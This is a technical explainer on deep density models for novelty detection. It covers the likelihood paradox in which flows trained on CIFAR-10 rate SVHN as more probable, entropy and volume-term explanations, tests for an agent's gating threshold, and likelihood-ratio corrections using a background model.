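# Correcting density-based novelty scores with likelihood ratios, typicality tests, complexity estimates and ensembles

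## What a density model is and how it scores novelty

A density model learns from a set of examples how probable every possible input is. After training on photographs of roads, it assigns any new image a likelihood, a number that should be large for images like the training photographs and small for images unlike them. Density models are therefore a natural choice for novelty detection, the task of recognising an input that comes from a different source than the training data. Researchers also call this anomaly detection or out-of-distribution detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces differences between these terms but acknowledges that the field uses them interchangeably. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that deep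 density models can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than their own training data, and much later work tries to correct for this.

### An agent that stops when its input is unfamiliar

A delivery robot whose controller learned to steer from daytime footage will still output a steering command at night or in snow, and the command doesn't show that the training footage contained no such scene. A gate is a rule meant to catch such inputs. It computes a novelty score for the current input, lets the agent act if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise makes the agent stop or ask a person for help.

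Christopher Bishop proposed using density to detect novel inputs in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). The intuition is that a network had little to learn from where training examples were scarce, so its output there deserves little trust. Bishop was worried about neural networks in industrial use, where novel input is an important source of error, and tested a novelty measure on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) state the rule as accepting an input if its density exceeds a threshold λ and treating it as an outlier otherwise. λ is often chosen so that the accepted region contains 95% of the probability of familiar data.

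Declining to answer was already a familiar idea in classification. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes the "reject option", in which a classifier passes a case to a human expert when the highest class probability falls below a threshold. This catches inputs that fall where two classes overlap, such as a scan that could show either a tumour or healthy tissue. It can miss inputs that belong to neither class, because a tumour classifier may still label a photograph of a cat with great confidence. Density models are meant to catch these inputs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes them as well suited to the role of a separate rejector, which filters inputs before they reach the main model. This is practical for an agent because its builders can add the filter without retraining the controller.

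### Density, log-likelihood and bits per dimension

Suppose a sensor measures a distance, and familiar readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The density at the centre of the curve is about 3.99. No probability can exceed 1, so this number cannot be one. A probability belongs to a region, and integrating the density over the region gives it:

$$P(\text{region}) = \int_{\text{region}} p(x)\,dx$$

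The probability that a reading falls in a band one centimetre wide at the centre is about 3.99 × 0.01, or 4%. The probability of any single exact reading is zero.

The value of a density also depends on units. If the same readings are expressed in millimetres, the density at the centre drops from 3.99 to 0.00399. Changing units rescales the density of every input by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that other invertible transformations of the data stretch some regions more than others, which can change which of two inputs has the higher density.

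Researchers usually train a density model by adjusting its parameters to maximize the average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the density) on the training examples. The density must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, so raising it in one place lowers it somewhere else. This is the main reason to expect low density on unfamiliar inputs, but it is weaker than it sounds because the training objective does not specify which inputs should lose density.

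Log-likelihoods of images are large negative numbers that grow with image size, so papers usually report bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

Here D is the number of values in the input, and a lower figure means a more probable input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the figure as the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value, apart from a small overhead. Each value takes 8 bits uncompressed. A small flow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on held-out photographs, or about 10,600 bits per image. Even a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension between two images of this size means that one density is about 2^307 times the other.

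There is a technical catch. Pixels are integers, and a continuous density can pile up ever narrower spikes on the integers, which drives the likelihood arbitrarily high without the model learning anything useful. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes the standard remedy, which is to add random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to every pixel value. The spikes then gain nothing. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) shows why the resulting number is meaningful. If q is the continuous density, then averaging it over the noise gives each original image x a true probability

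$$Q(x) = \int_{[0,1]^D} q(x+u)\,du$$

and the average log-density of the noisy images is a lower bound on the average of log Q(x). Rescaling needs care too. *StAD* (2026), a paper on fast likelihood computation, writes bits per dimension with an additive offset, and such an offset can account for pixel scaling: if the model works on pixel values divided by 256, the offset is 8 bits. Anyone who compares figures from two codebases should check this first.

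### How different models produce a log-likelihood

**Autoregressive models** build the image one value at a time. The network predicts a distribution for each value given all the earlier ones, and the product of these predictions is the probability of the whole:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The log-likelihood is therefore a sum of D terms and can be computed exactly. PixelCNN, the best-known image model of this kind, predicts a discrete distribution over the 256 possible values of each colour channel, so its output is an actual probability. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) note in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, that generating a new sample this way can be slow because the values must be produced in sequence. This hardly matters for a gate, which only scores inputs.

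**Normalizing flows** use an invertible network f that turns an input x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size. Training pushes the vectors z to look like draws from simple Gaussian noise, whose density is known. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of x:

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\log p_Z(f(x))}_{\text{latent term}} + \underbrace{\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|}_{\text{volume term}}$$

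The latent term measures how probable the noise vector is. The volume term is the logarithm of the factor by which f stretches a small region around x. In the sensor example, f subtracts the mean and divides by 0.1, so it stretches everything tenfold. At the centre, the latent term is −0.92 and the volume term is log 10 = 2.30. Their sum is 1.38, the logarithm of 3.99. The stretch is the same everywhere in this example, but in most deep flows it varies from input to input. An input can therefore have a high likelihood because of its volume term, even if its noise vector is not especially probable.

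The determinant would be slow to compute for an arbitrary network on an image with 3,072 values. Glow, the flow that Nalisnick and colleagues studied most closely, avoids this with coupling layers. Each layer copies half the values unchanged and also feeds them to small networks, which compute how much to scale and shift the other half. The layer's contribution to the volume term is just the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors.

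**Variational autoencoders** describe an input through a shorter code z. A decoder network gives the probability of the input for each code, p(x | z), and the likelihood is the average of this over all possible codes. Nobody can compute that average for a deep network. An encoder network q(z | x) instead proposes codes that could plausibly have produced x, which yields a lower bound:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

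The first term on the right rewards codes from which the decoder can reproduce the input. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises codes that deviate from the distribution p(z), which is fixed in advance. Duarte and colleagues warn that the gap between the bound and the true value can be large. This makes novelty scores harder to interpret, because the encoder was trained only on familiar inputs. A poor value of the bound on an unfamiliar input may reflect a low density, a poor approximation by the encoder, or both.

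**Flow-matching and diffusion models** are behind today's best image generators. In flow matching, a network learns a velocity field v that carries noise, at time 0, to data, at time 1. To score an input x, a solver runs the motion backwards to find the noise point x₀ it came from and adds up the divergence of v along the way, meaning the rate at which the motion spreads nearby points apart:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v(x_t,t)\,dt$$

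This is the change-of-variables formula again, with the volume term accumulated in small steps. Diffusion models learn to remove noise gradually. Their training objective gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and converting the model into an equation of the same type gives the log-likelihood exactly, up to numerical error. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) use the second method in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

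These models fit images well. *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* (2026) reports 2.85 bits per dimension on a standard photograph dataset, compared with 2.99 for ordinary flow matching and 3.35 for the original Glow. But scoring with them is slow. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that an accurate likelihood usually takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations, which is hard to fit into the time available to a robot that must decide several times a second. The paper trains a network to predict the accumulated divergence over long stretches of time, which reduces the computation about a hundredfold. *StAD* reports a reduction of about a factor of four compared with the usual estimator. Its average score on the same photographs stays within about 0.02 bits per dimension of that estimator's,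 though the difference varies somewhat from image to image. This variation matters more than the average for a gate, which judges one input at a time.

### From log-likelihood to a decision

A novelty score is any number computed from an input that should be higher for unfamiliar inputs. Bishop's rule amounts to using −log p(x), and bits per dimension is the same score on another scale. Suppose a detector gives these scores to five familiar and five unfamiliar images:

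- familiar: 2.9, 3.1, 3.3, 3.5, 3.8
- unfamiliar: 3.4, 3.7, 4.0, 4.2, 4.6

The detector flags every image that scores above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar images it flags, and the detection rate is the share of unfamiliar images it flags.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 60% | 100% |
| 3.6 | 20% | 80% |
| 3.9 | 0% | 60% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. In the example, the unfamiliar image scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score familiar inputs higher than unfamiliar ones. Reversing the sign of every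 score in the example would give an AUROC of 0.12.

Is low density the right thing to rank by? Under one assumption it is the best possible choice. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, implies that the highest detection rate at any given false-alarm rate comes from ranking inputs by the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

Bishop assumed that novel inputs are spread evenly over the input space. The numerator of r is then constant, so ranking by r is the same as ranking by low density. Järve and colleagues add that the rule therefore also achieves the best possible AUROC. The whole argument depends on this assumption, which is strange for raw images. Images drawn evenly from all possible pixel values look like television static, whereas the unfamiliar inputs a robot will meet are things like snow, glare and a dirty lens.

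AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 100 to every score in the example would leave it at 0.88 but make all three thresholds useless. So even with a good AUROC, the engineer still has to choose a threshold, and Salehi and colleagues list this choice among the field's challenges. The engineer can set the false-alarm rate using only familiar data. If 95% of familiar scores fall below the threshold, the rate is about 5%, though even that may be far too high for an agent that checks thousands of inputs in one episode. The detection rate is harder to estimate because that requires unfamiliar examples.

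Scores for familiar data should come from held-out examples. Duarte and colleagues explain that a sufficiently flexible density model, trained without restraint, ends up placing all its probability on the training examples. Real models stop well short of that, but they still tend to favor their training data. The small Glow model averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images and 3.464 on held-out images from the same source, so a threshold based on the training scores would raise too many false alarms.

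### The image datasets

Most published tests of these scores use a handful of public image collections:

- **CIFAR-10**: colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels.
- **SVHN**: colour photographs of house numbers, also 32 by 32 pixels.
- **FashionMNIST**: greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags, 28 by 28 pixels.
- **MNIST**: greyscale handwritten digits, also 28 by 28 pixels.
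- **CelebA**: colour photographs of celebrities' faces.

In a typical test, researchers train a density model on one image dataset and treat another as unfamiliar. The usual pairs, listed with the training set first, are CIFAR-10 with SVHN, FashionMNIST with MNIST, and CelebA with SVHN, all of which a person could tell apart at a glance.

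## Checking whether raw likelihood ranks inputs the wrong way round

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a small Glow model on CIFAR-10 and measured bits per dimension on several kinds of image. A lower value means the image is more probable under the model, so every unfamiliar kind should have had higher values than the held-out CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Input | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, held-out photographs | 3.464 |
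| SVHN, house numbers | 2.389 |
| Plain grey image | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 |

The log-likelihood of the house numbers was 1.075 bits per dimension higher than that of the photographs. Over 3,072 values that is about 3,300 bits per image, so the density of a typical house number is around 2^3300 times that of a typical photograph. A plain grey image scores about 8,800 bits higher than the photographs. A gate that stops the agent at low density would not stop it for the house numbers or the grey image. It would stop it for random pixels, so testing the gate only on random noise would be misleading.

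The whole histogram of SVHN scores lies at higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 histogram, so outliers don't explain the result. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST behaves the same way. It averages 2.958 bits per dimension (lower means more likely) on held-out clothing, 1.833 on MNIST digits and 0.339 on an all-black image.

However, the error depends on which dataset the model was trained on. A Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured the AUROC with each dataset as the training set, for both Glow and RealNVP, an older flow that also uses coupling layers.

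| Trained on | Unfamiliar set | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reversing the sign of the score would turn an AUROC of 0.06 into 0.94, but it would also ruin the detectors trained on SVHN and MNIST. It also wouldn't help a CIFAR-10 model tested on celebrity faces, where the score performs close to chance.

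Other kinds of density model have the same fault. Nalisnick and colleagues found it in PixelCNN and in a variational autoencoder, on two dataset pairs, CIFAR-10 with SVHN and FashionMNIST with MNIST. In Glow, it was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent type of image generator, can also fail badly at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

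### The volume term

To see which part of Glow's log-likelihood favours the house numbers, Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the latent term and the volume term separately. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, which is the right way round. The volume term was much higher for SVHN and outweighed it. The same term dominates when Glow ranks images within CIFAR-10. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that the ranking of test images by log-likelihood had a rank correlation of 0.9975 with the volume term and only 0.588 with the latent term. (A rank correlation of 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.)

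In an ordinary Glow, the reversal shows up in the volume term, but removing that term does not remove the reversal. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers shift values but never scale them, so the volume term is the same for every input and cannot affect the ranking. This model still assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. Results from PixelCNN, which has no volume term, support the same conclusion.

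### Same average, smaller variance

The constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse. Write p for the model's density, p* for the source of the training data and q for the unfamiliar source. The ranking is reversed on average if log p(x) has a higher expected value under q than under p*. Nalisnick and colleagues expand log p(x) to second order around a point x₀, where g is the gradient and C is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature:

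$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top (x-x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^\top C\,(x-x_0)$$

Now take the expectation under q and subtract the expectation under p*. The constant cancels. If both sources have the same average image and x₀ is that image, the gradient term vanishes too. This leaves half the trace of the curvature times the difference between the covariance matrices:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[C\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right]$$

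Near a peak of the density the curvature is negative, so the source with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. In the constant-volume Glow, the curvature for colour channel c is −α_c²/σ², where α_c depends on the network's weights and σ² is the variance of the latent noise. The variances for red, green and blue, summed over all pixel positions, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Putting them in gives

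$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}} \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right] \ge 0$$

Squares cannot be negative, so the formula favours SVHN whatever weights the network learns. The paper's summary is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Experiments also matched the formula's predictions. Pulling pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has a higher variance than CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and a Glow trained on ImageNet gave both a higher likelihood than ImageNet itself.

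But the derivation makes strong assumptions. Its second-order expansion is accurate only near x₀, and real images lie far from the average image. The two averages, which it treats as equal, differ by up to 38 of the 256 brightness levels at some positions. It also treats the covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores all correlation between pixels. Finally, it applies only to constant-volume flows with a log-concave latent density, such as a Gaussian.

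Ignoring the correlations makes a big difference. In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal (2019) object that two sources can have the same average and different variances without overlapping, like a ball in the hole of a ring. They found that a plane completely separates FashionMNIST from MNIST, and that a network with only three hidden units can tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN with over 95% accuracy on each.

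They also fitted a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10. Its average log-likelihood was 5,060 on held-out photographs and about −199,000 on SVHN, and its AUROC was 1.0. The log-density of a Gaussian is exactly quadratic, so the second-order expansion is exact here. It gives the opposite answer because it now includes the correlations. House numbers vary less overall, but they must deviate more along some directions in which CIFAR-10 photographs hardly vary. The Gaussian is still not a safe detector, because its density is highest at the average training image, so a featureless blur would get a higher density than any photograph.

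Lu and colleagues tested the variance explanation more directly by adding a little random noise to the SVHN images. The pixel variance rose from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so the formula predicts almost no change in likelihood. Yet the likelihood of the noisy images fell below that of CIFAR-10. (The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but the reported rise fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 brightness levels.) Low variance can raise likelihood, as the greying test shows, but it cannot be the main reason an ordinary Glow gives SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10.

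### Low entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an explanation that requires no expansion and no assumption about averages. It uses two quantities. The entropy H[q] = −E_q[log q(x)] measures how varied the source q is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the expected value of log q(x) − log p(x) under q. It measures how badly the model p fits q, and it is never negative. Adding and subtracting log q(x) gives

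$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = -H[q] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The same identity holds for the training source p*. The unfamiliar source therefore gets the higher average likelihood whenever

$$H[q] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) < H[p^*] + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

A poor fit counts against the unfamiliar source, but a low enough entropy can more than make up for it.

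Raw likelihood can rank inputs the wrong way round even when the model is perfect. Suppose a familiar input consists of independent values, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. Unfamiliar inputs are the same except that their standard deviation is 0.5. In natural-log units, their entropy is lower by 0.693 per value and their divergence from the model is 0.318 per value, so their average log-likelihood is higher by the difference, 0.375 per value. If low likelihood is used to detect unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC is about 0.30 when an input has one value, 0.02 when it has ten and practically zero when it has thousands.

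Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also show when a reversed average implies a reversed ranking of individual inputs. Let μ > 0 be the average amount by which an unfamiliar input's log-likelihood exceeds a familiar one's, and let s² be the variance of that difference. Chebyshev's inequality then implies that the unfamiliar input has the higher likelihood with probability at least 1 − s²/μ². In the example, this bound is above 99.8% with 3,072 values.

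The published Glow figures allow a rough check on real images. SVHN takes 2.057 bits per dimension under a Glow trained on SVHN and 2.389 under one trained on CIFAR-10. The entropy of SVHN contributes equally to both figures, so the difference of 0.33, or about 1,000 bits per image, must come from the CIFAR-10 model's worse fit to SVHN. That model still assigns higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images because SVHN has much lower entropy.

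Entropy also explains the noise experiment. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 brightness levels hardly changes the variance of an image, but it has an entropy of about 2.8 bits per value. No model can average fewer bits than that on the noisy images, whereas Glow averaged only 2.39 on the clean ones.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge a gap in this explanation. If house numbers never occur in the source of the CIFAR-10 photographs, a perfect model would give them a density of zero. The divergence would then be infinite, and no entropy could offset it. The real divergence is finite, so imperfect models must cause part of the error. Researchers also have no reliable way to measure the entropy of image datasets directly, and the entropy of continuous data depends on the coordinates, as density does.

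Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, manipulated entropy by perturbing each input before the flow scored it, with stronger perturbations for inputs that less resembled a stored set of familiar examples. This restored the expected ordering on standard benchmarks, which supports the idea that entropy drives the scores. But the similarity measure may account for most of the detection, since the ordering was correct even when the flow received only noise in place of the image.

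### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

These models assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images partly because training does little to prevent it. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density there is another with the same values on the training examples and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of other images. Both have the same training likelihood, so the kind of solution a network reaches depends on its architecture and training procedure.

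A flow's likelihood depends on how each coupling layer uses the pixels it leaves unchanged to shift and scale the others. A large scale increases the volume term, but it also magnifies the shifted values and pushes the noise vector away from the centre of the Gaussian, which lowers the latent term. The layer can avoid this penalty at a large scale only if the shift cancels the pixel almost exactly, leaving little to magnify. The likelihood is therefore high when the network can predict the changed pixels from the unchanged ones.

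In the standard layout, the two groups of pixels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so the easiest way to predict a pixel is to assume it resembles its neighbours. This works for clothing, digits, faces and house numbers. It works best on large areas of a single colour, which explains the extreme scores of plain images. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the outputs of individual layers and found that a RealNVP trained on clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits about as well as those of clothing.

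They then tried to block this shortcut by having each layer predict one half of the image from the other half. The first layer predicted poorly, as expected. But the second and third reconstructed the missing halves almost perfectly, even for digits, whose shapes the network could not have learned from clothing. This was possible because the first layer had encoded information about the top half of the image in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it.

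Making such shortcuts harder improved the ranking. One change forced the information inside each layer's network through a narrow bottleneck. With a bottleneck of 10 or 50 values, a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST gave clothing a much higher likelihood than digits. The same change helped when the model was trained on CelebA, but SVHN images still received slightly higher likelihoods than CelebA images. This is good evidence that these shortcuts contribute to the wrong ranking, but blocking them doesn't fully correct it.

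Flows have the capacity to tell the datasets apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, it separated the two cleanly. But it still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so lowering the likelihood of one unfamiliar dataset does not necessarily lower it for others. Replacing pixels with features from a network trained to classify photographs brought a larger improvement, raising the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.06 to 0.73.

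### A preference for simple images

Coupling layers cannot fully explain the fault, because models without them have it too. Lu and colleagues compared several kinds of network, including flows, autoregressive models, a diffusion model and networks trained only to represent images. For networks that don't output a likelihood, they estimated density from how much the network stretches space around an input. They then ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density.

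The rankings were often similar, with smooth images on plain backgrounds first and busy, textured images last. The diffusion model and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, had a rank correlation of 0.89, and both rankings also tracked how far JPEG could compress the images. The ranking from DINOv2, an image-representation network, was nearly unrelated to most of the others, probably because DINOv2 was trained on much larger images and the CIFAR-10 images had to be enlarged for it. On full-size ImageNet photographs, its ranking correlated reasonably well with the diffusion model's, at 0.54 or higher.

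To remove the simple images from training, Lu and colleagues retrained three models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, and then on only the single lowest-density image. The table compares each resulting ranking of the test images with the ranking by the fully trained model. Where there are two figures, they come from two stages of training.

| Model | Lowest-density 10% | One image | Untrained |
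|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.48 |
| iGPT (autoregressive) | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.03 |
| PixelCNN++ (autoregressive) | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.02 |

A Glow model trained on one complicated photograph ranks unseen images almost the same way as one trained on all 50,000. Its scores within this dataset evidently depend very little on how common such images were in training. PixelCNN++ broke down when trained on one image, perhaps because it overfitted that image's colours and textures. The results for untrained models show that Glow's architecture already favours simple images, whereas iGPT acquires this preference in training. Lu and colleagues do not claim to know why such different networks end up with the same preference.

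These findings supply the step missing from the entropy explanation. Networks learn general rules that fit almost any natural image, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The divergence for unfamiliar images therefore stays small, so the difference in entropy determines the ranking.

The latent distribution also affects the ranking. Most models use a single Gaussian, although real data often form separate clusters. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) argue that stretching one Gaussian over several clusters leaves high density between them. In a two-dimensional example, inputs between two clusters had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of familiar inputs. With one Gaussian per cluster, the average for the inputs in between dropped to −40.11. The same change made a Glow model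 trained on trousers and sneakers assign a much lower likelihood to digits. But it had only a limited effect on Glow for CIFAR-10, even on small, hand-picked subsets, so the single Gaussian seems unlikely to be the main cause.

### Why tabular data rarely show the fault

Raw likelihood seems to work much better when an agent's sensors deliver a short list of numbers, such as joint angles, motor currents and temperatures. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested raw likelihood on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detection. They trained a simple volume-preserving flow on half of the normal examples in each dataset and tested it on the other half and the anomalies. They repeated this ten times and compared the flow with 13 other detectors.

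The flow had the best average AUROC, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the runner-up. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 only on the yeast dataset, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5 there, so the dataset is probably hard for any method. The absolute figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each detector's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets.

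The paper also proposes a formal definition of the fault. A dataset shows the fault only if most other detectors beat the flow and the smallest of their margins exceeds a set amount. None of the 47 datasets met this definition. The second condition is very lenient towards the flow, since one detector that barely beats it is enough to stop a dataset from counting as showing the fault. But the largest margin by which any detector beat the flow was only 0.166, so a less lenient rule would not have found a failure like that of CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

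Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to two properties of tabular data. One is its small size, as most of the datasets have fewer than 100 features. If lower entropy gives the unfamiliar data a slightly higher likelihood per value, the total gain grows with the number of values. To test this, they reduced images to a smaller number of statistically independent components before training. For models trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. An AUROC below 0.5 still means the ranking is reversed, so size cannot be the only cause.

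The other property is weaker correlation between features. The researchers estimated how many independent directions each dataset varies in and divided this by its number of features. The ratio was at most 2% for four image datasets, but 39% to 81% for four tabular datasets listed as examples. This fits the finding that flows exploit correlations between neighbouring pixels.

Neither property guarantees that raw likelihood will work on a new table. The argument about size applies only when anomalies have lower entropy than normal data, which engineers usually don't know in advance. A stuck sensor that repeats the same value is plausibly one such anomaly. Kim and colleagues also exclude raw genomic data, which can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated features. A robot's camera images, depth maps and long vibration recordings are more like photographs than like the tables in ADBench.

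### A checking procedure

The experiments above suggest tests to run on any density model before using it in a gate. These tests need no new training, only held-out familiar inputs and some images that are easy to collect or make.

1. **Familiar inputs.** Score several thousand held-out examples in bits per dimension and record the 1st and 99th percentiles. For a flow, record the latent and volume terms separately as well.
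2. **Constant inputs.** Score images of a single colour, including black, white and the average colour of the training data. For a robot these stand in for a covered lens or a dead camera.
3. **Smoothed inputs.** Blur held-out images in several steps, and separately pull their pixel values towards mid-grey. If the novelty score falls as detail disappears, the model is ranking by simplicity.
4. **Noisy inputs.** Add noise in steps, starting at one or two brightness levels and ending with random pixels. A sharp rise at the first step means that a small change in camera noise could trigger false alarms.
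5. **Foreign inputs.** Score at least one real dataset that looks simpler than the training data and one that looks more complicated. For an agent, add recordings of conditions it might meet, such as fog, darkness or an unfamiliar building.
6. **Samples from the model.** Score images that the model itself generates. Just and Ghosal found that samples from PixelCNN++ had much higher likelihoods than its training images, which indicates a poor fit.

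Next, compute the AUROC of each set against the held-out inputs, and the share of each set that falls outside each of the two percentiles. Both tails matter. Suppose 98% of a robot's familiar frames score between 2.2 and 4.9 bits per dimension, and four new conditions give these averages:

| Condition | Average score | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | 0.6 | below the familiar range |
| Fog | 1.8 | below the familiar range |
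| Heavy snowfall | 5.6 | above the familiar range |
| Unfamiliar building | 3.4 | inside the familiar range |

A gate that stops the robot when the score exceeds 4.9 would catch the snowfall and miss the rest. Adding a lower limit of 2.2 would also catch most covered lenses and fog. Using both limits is the basic idea of a typicality test. The unfamiliar building would still pass because its scores are very similar to those of familiar frames, so no upper or lower threshold on raw likelihood can separate them. Models trained on CIFAR-10 have the same problem with celebrity faces.

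## Dividing out a background model

An unfamiliar building can get the same likelihood as a familiar frame because much of an image's likelihood comes from features that both images share, such as smooth walls and matching neighbouring pixels. A second density model, called a background model, can estimate how much these shared features contribute. Subtracting its log-likelihood from the main model's should leave the part specific to the training data. Ren, Liu and colleagues proposed this correction for deep density models in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). Most later variants keep the subtraction but change the background model.

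### Background and semantic parts

Ren and colleagues assume that every input x consists of a background part x_B, which follows general statistics, and a semantic part x_S, which contains patterns specific to the training data. In a picture of a shirt, the background is the black surround. In a text it is common words such as "the", and in a genome it is the ordinary sequence between short meaningful motifs. Nobody has to label which pixels or letters belong to which part. If the parts are independent, then p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). With p₀ for the background model, the log-likelihood ratio becomes

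$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \log\frac{p(x_B)}{p_0(x_B)} + \log\frac{p(x_S)}{p_0(x_S)}$$

The method assumes that both models predict the background equally well, so the first term vanishes. It also assumes that the main model predicts the specific patterns of familiar inputs better than the background model does, so the second term is high for those inputs. A high ratio therefore indicates a familiar input, and the novelty score is the ratio with its sign reversed.

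The background model has the same architecture as the main model but is trained on corrupted copies of the training data. Each value in an example has a probability μ of being swapped for a random one. This breaks up shapes and motifs but preserves cruder statistics, such as roughly how much of the image is black. Ren and colleagues found that a μ of 0.1 to 0.2 worked well in most experiments, although clothing images usually needed 0.3. They also tried a penalty of strength λ on large network weights, which further limits the detail the background model learns. Scoring takes twice as long because each input passes through two models.

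For an autoregressive model, the ratio is a sum over positions:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log\frac{p(x_d \mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})}{p_0(x_d \mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})}$$

This makes it possible to map each pixel's contribution. In Ren and colleagues' maps for images of clothing and digits, the black pixels around the object dominated the raw likelihood, while the object dominated the ratio.

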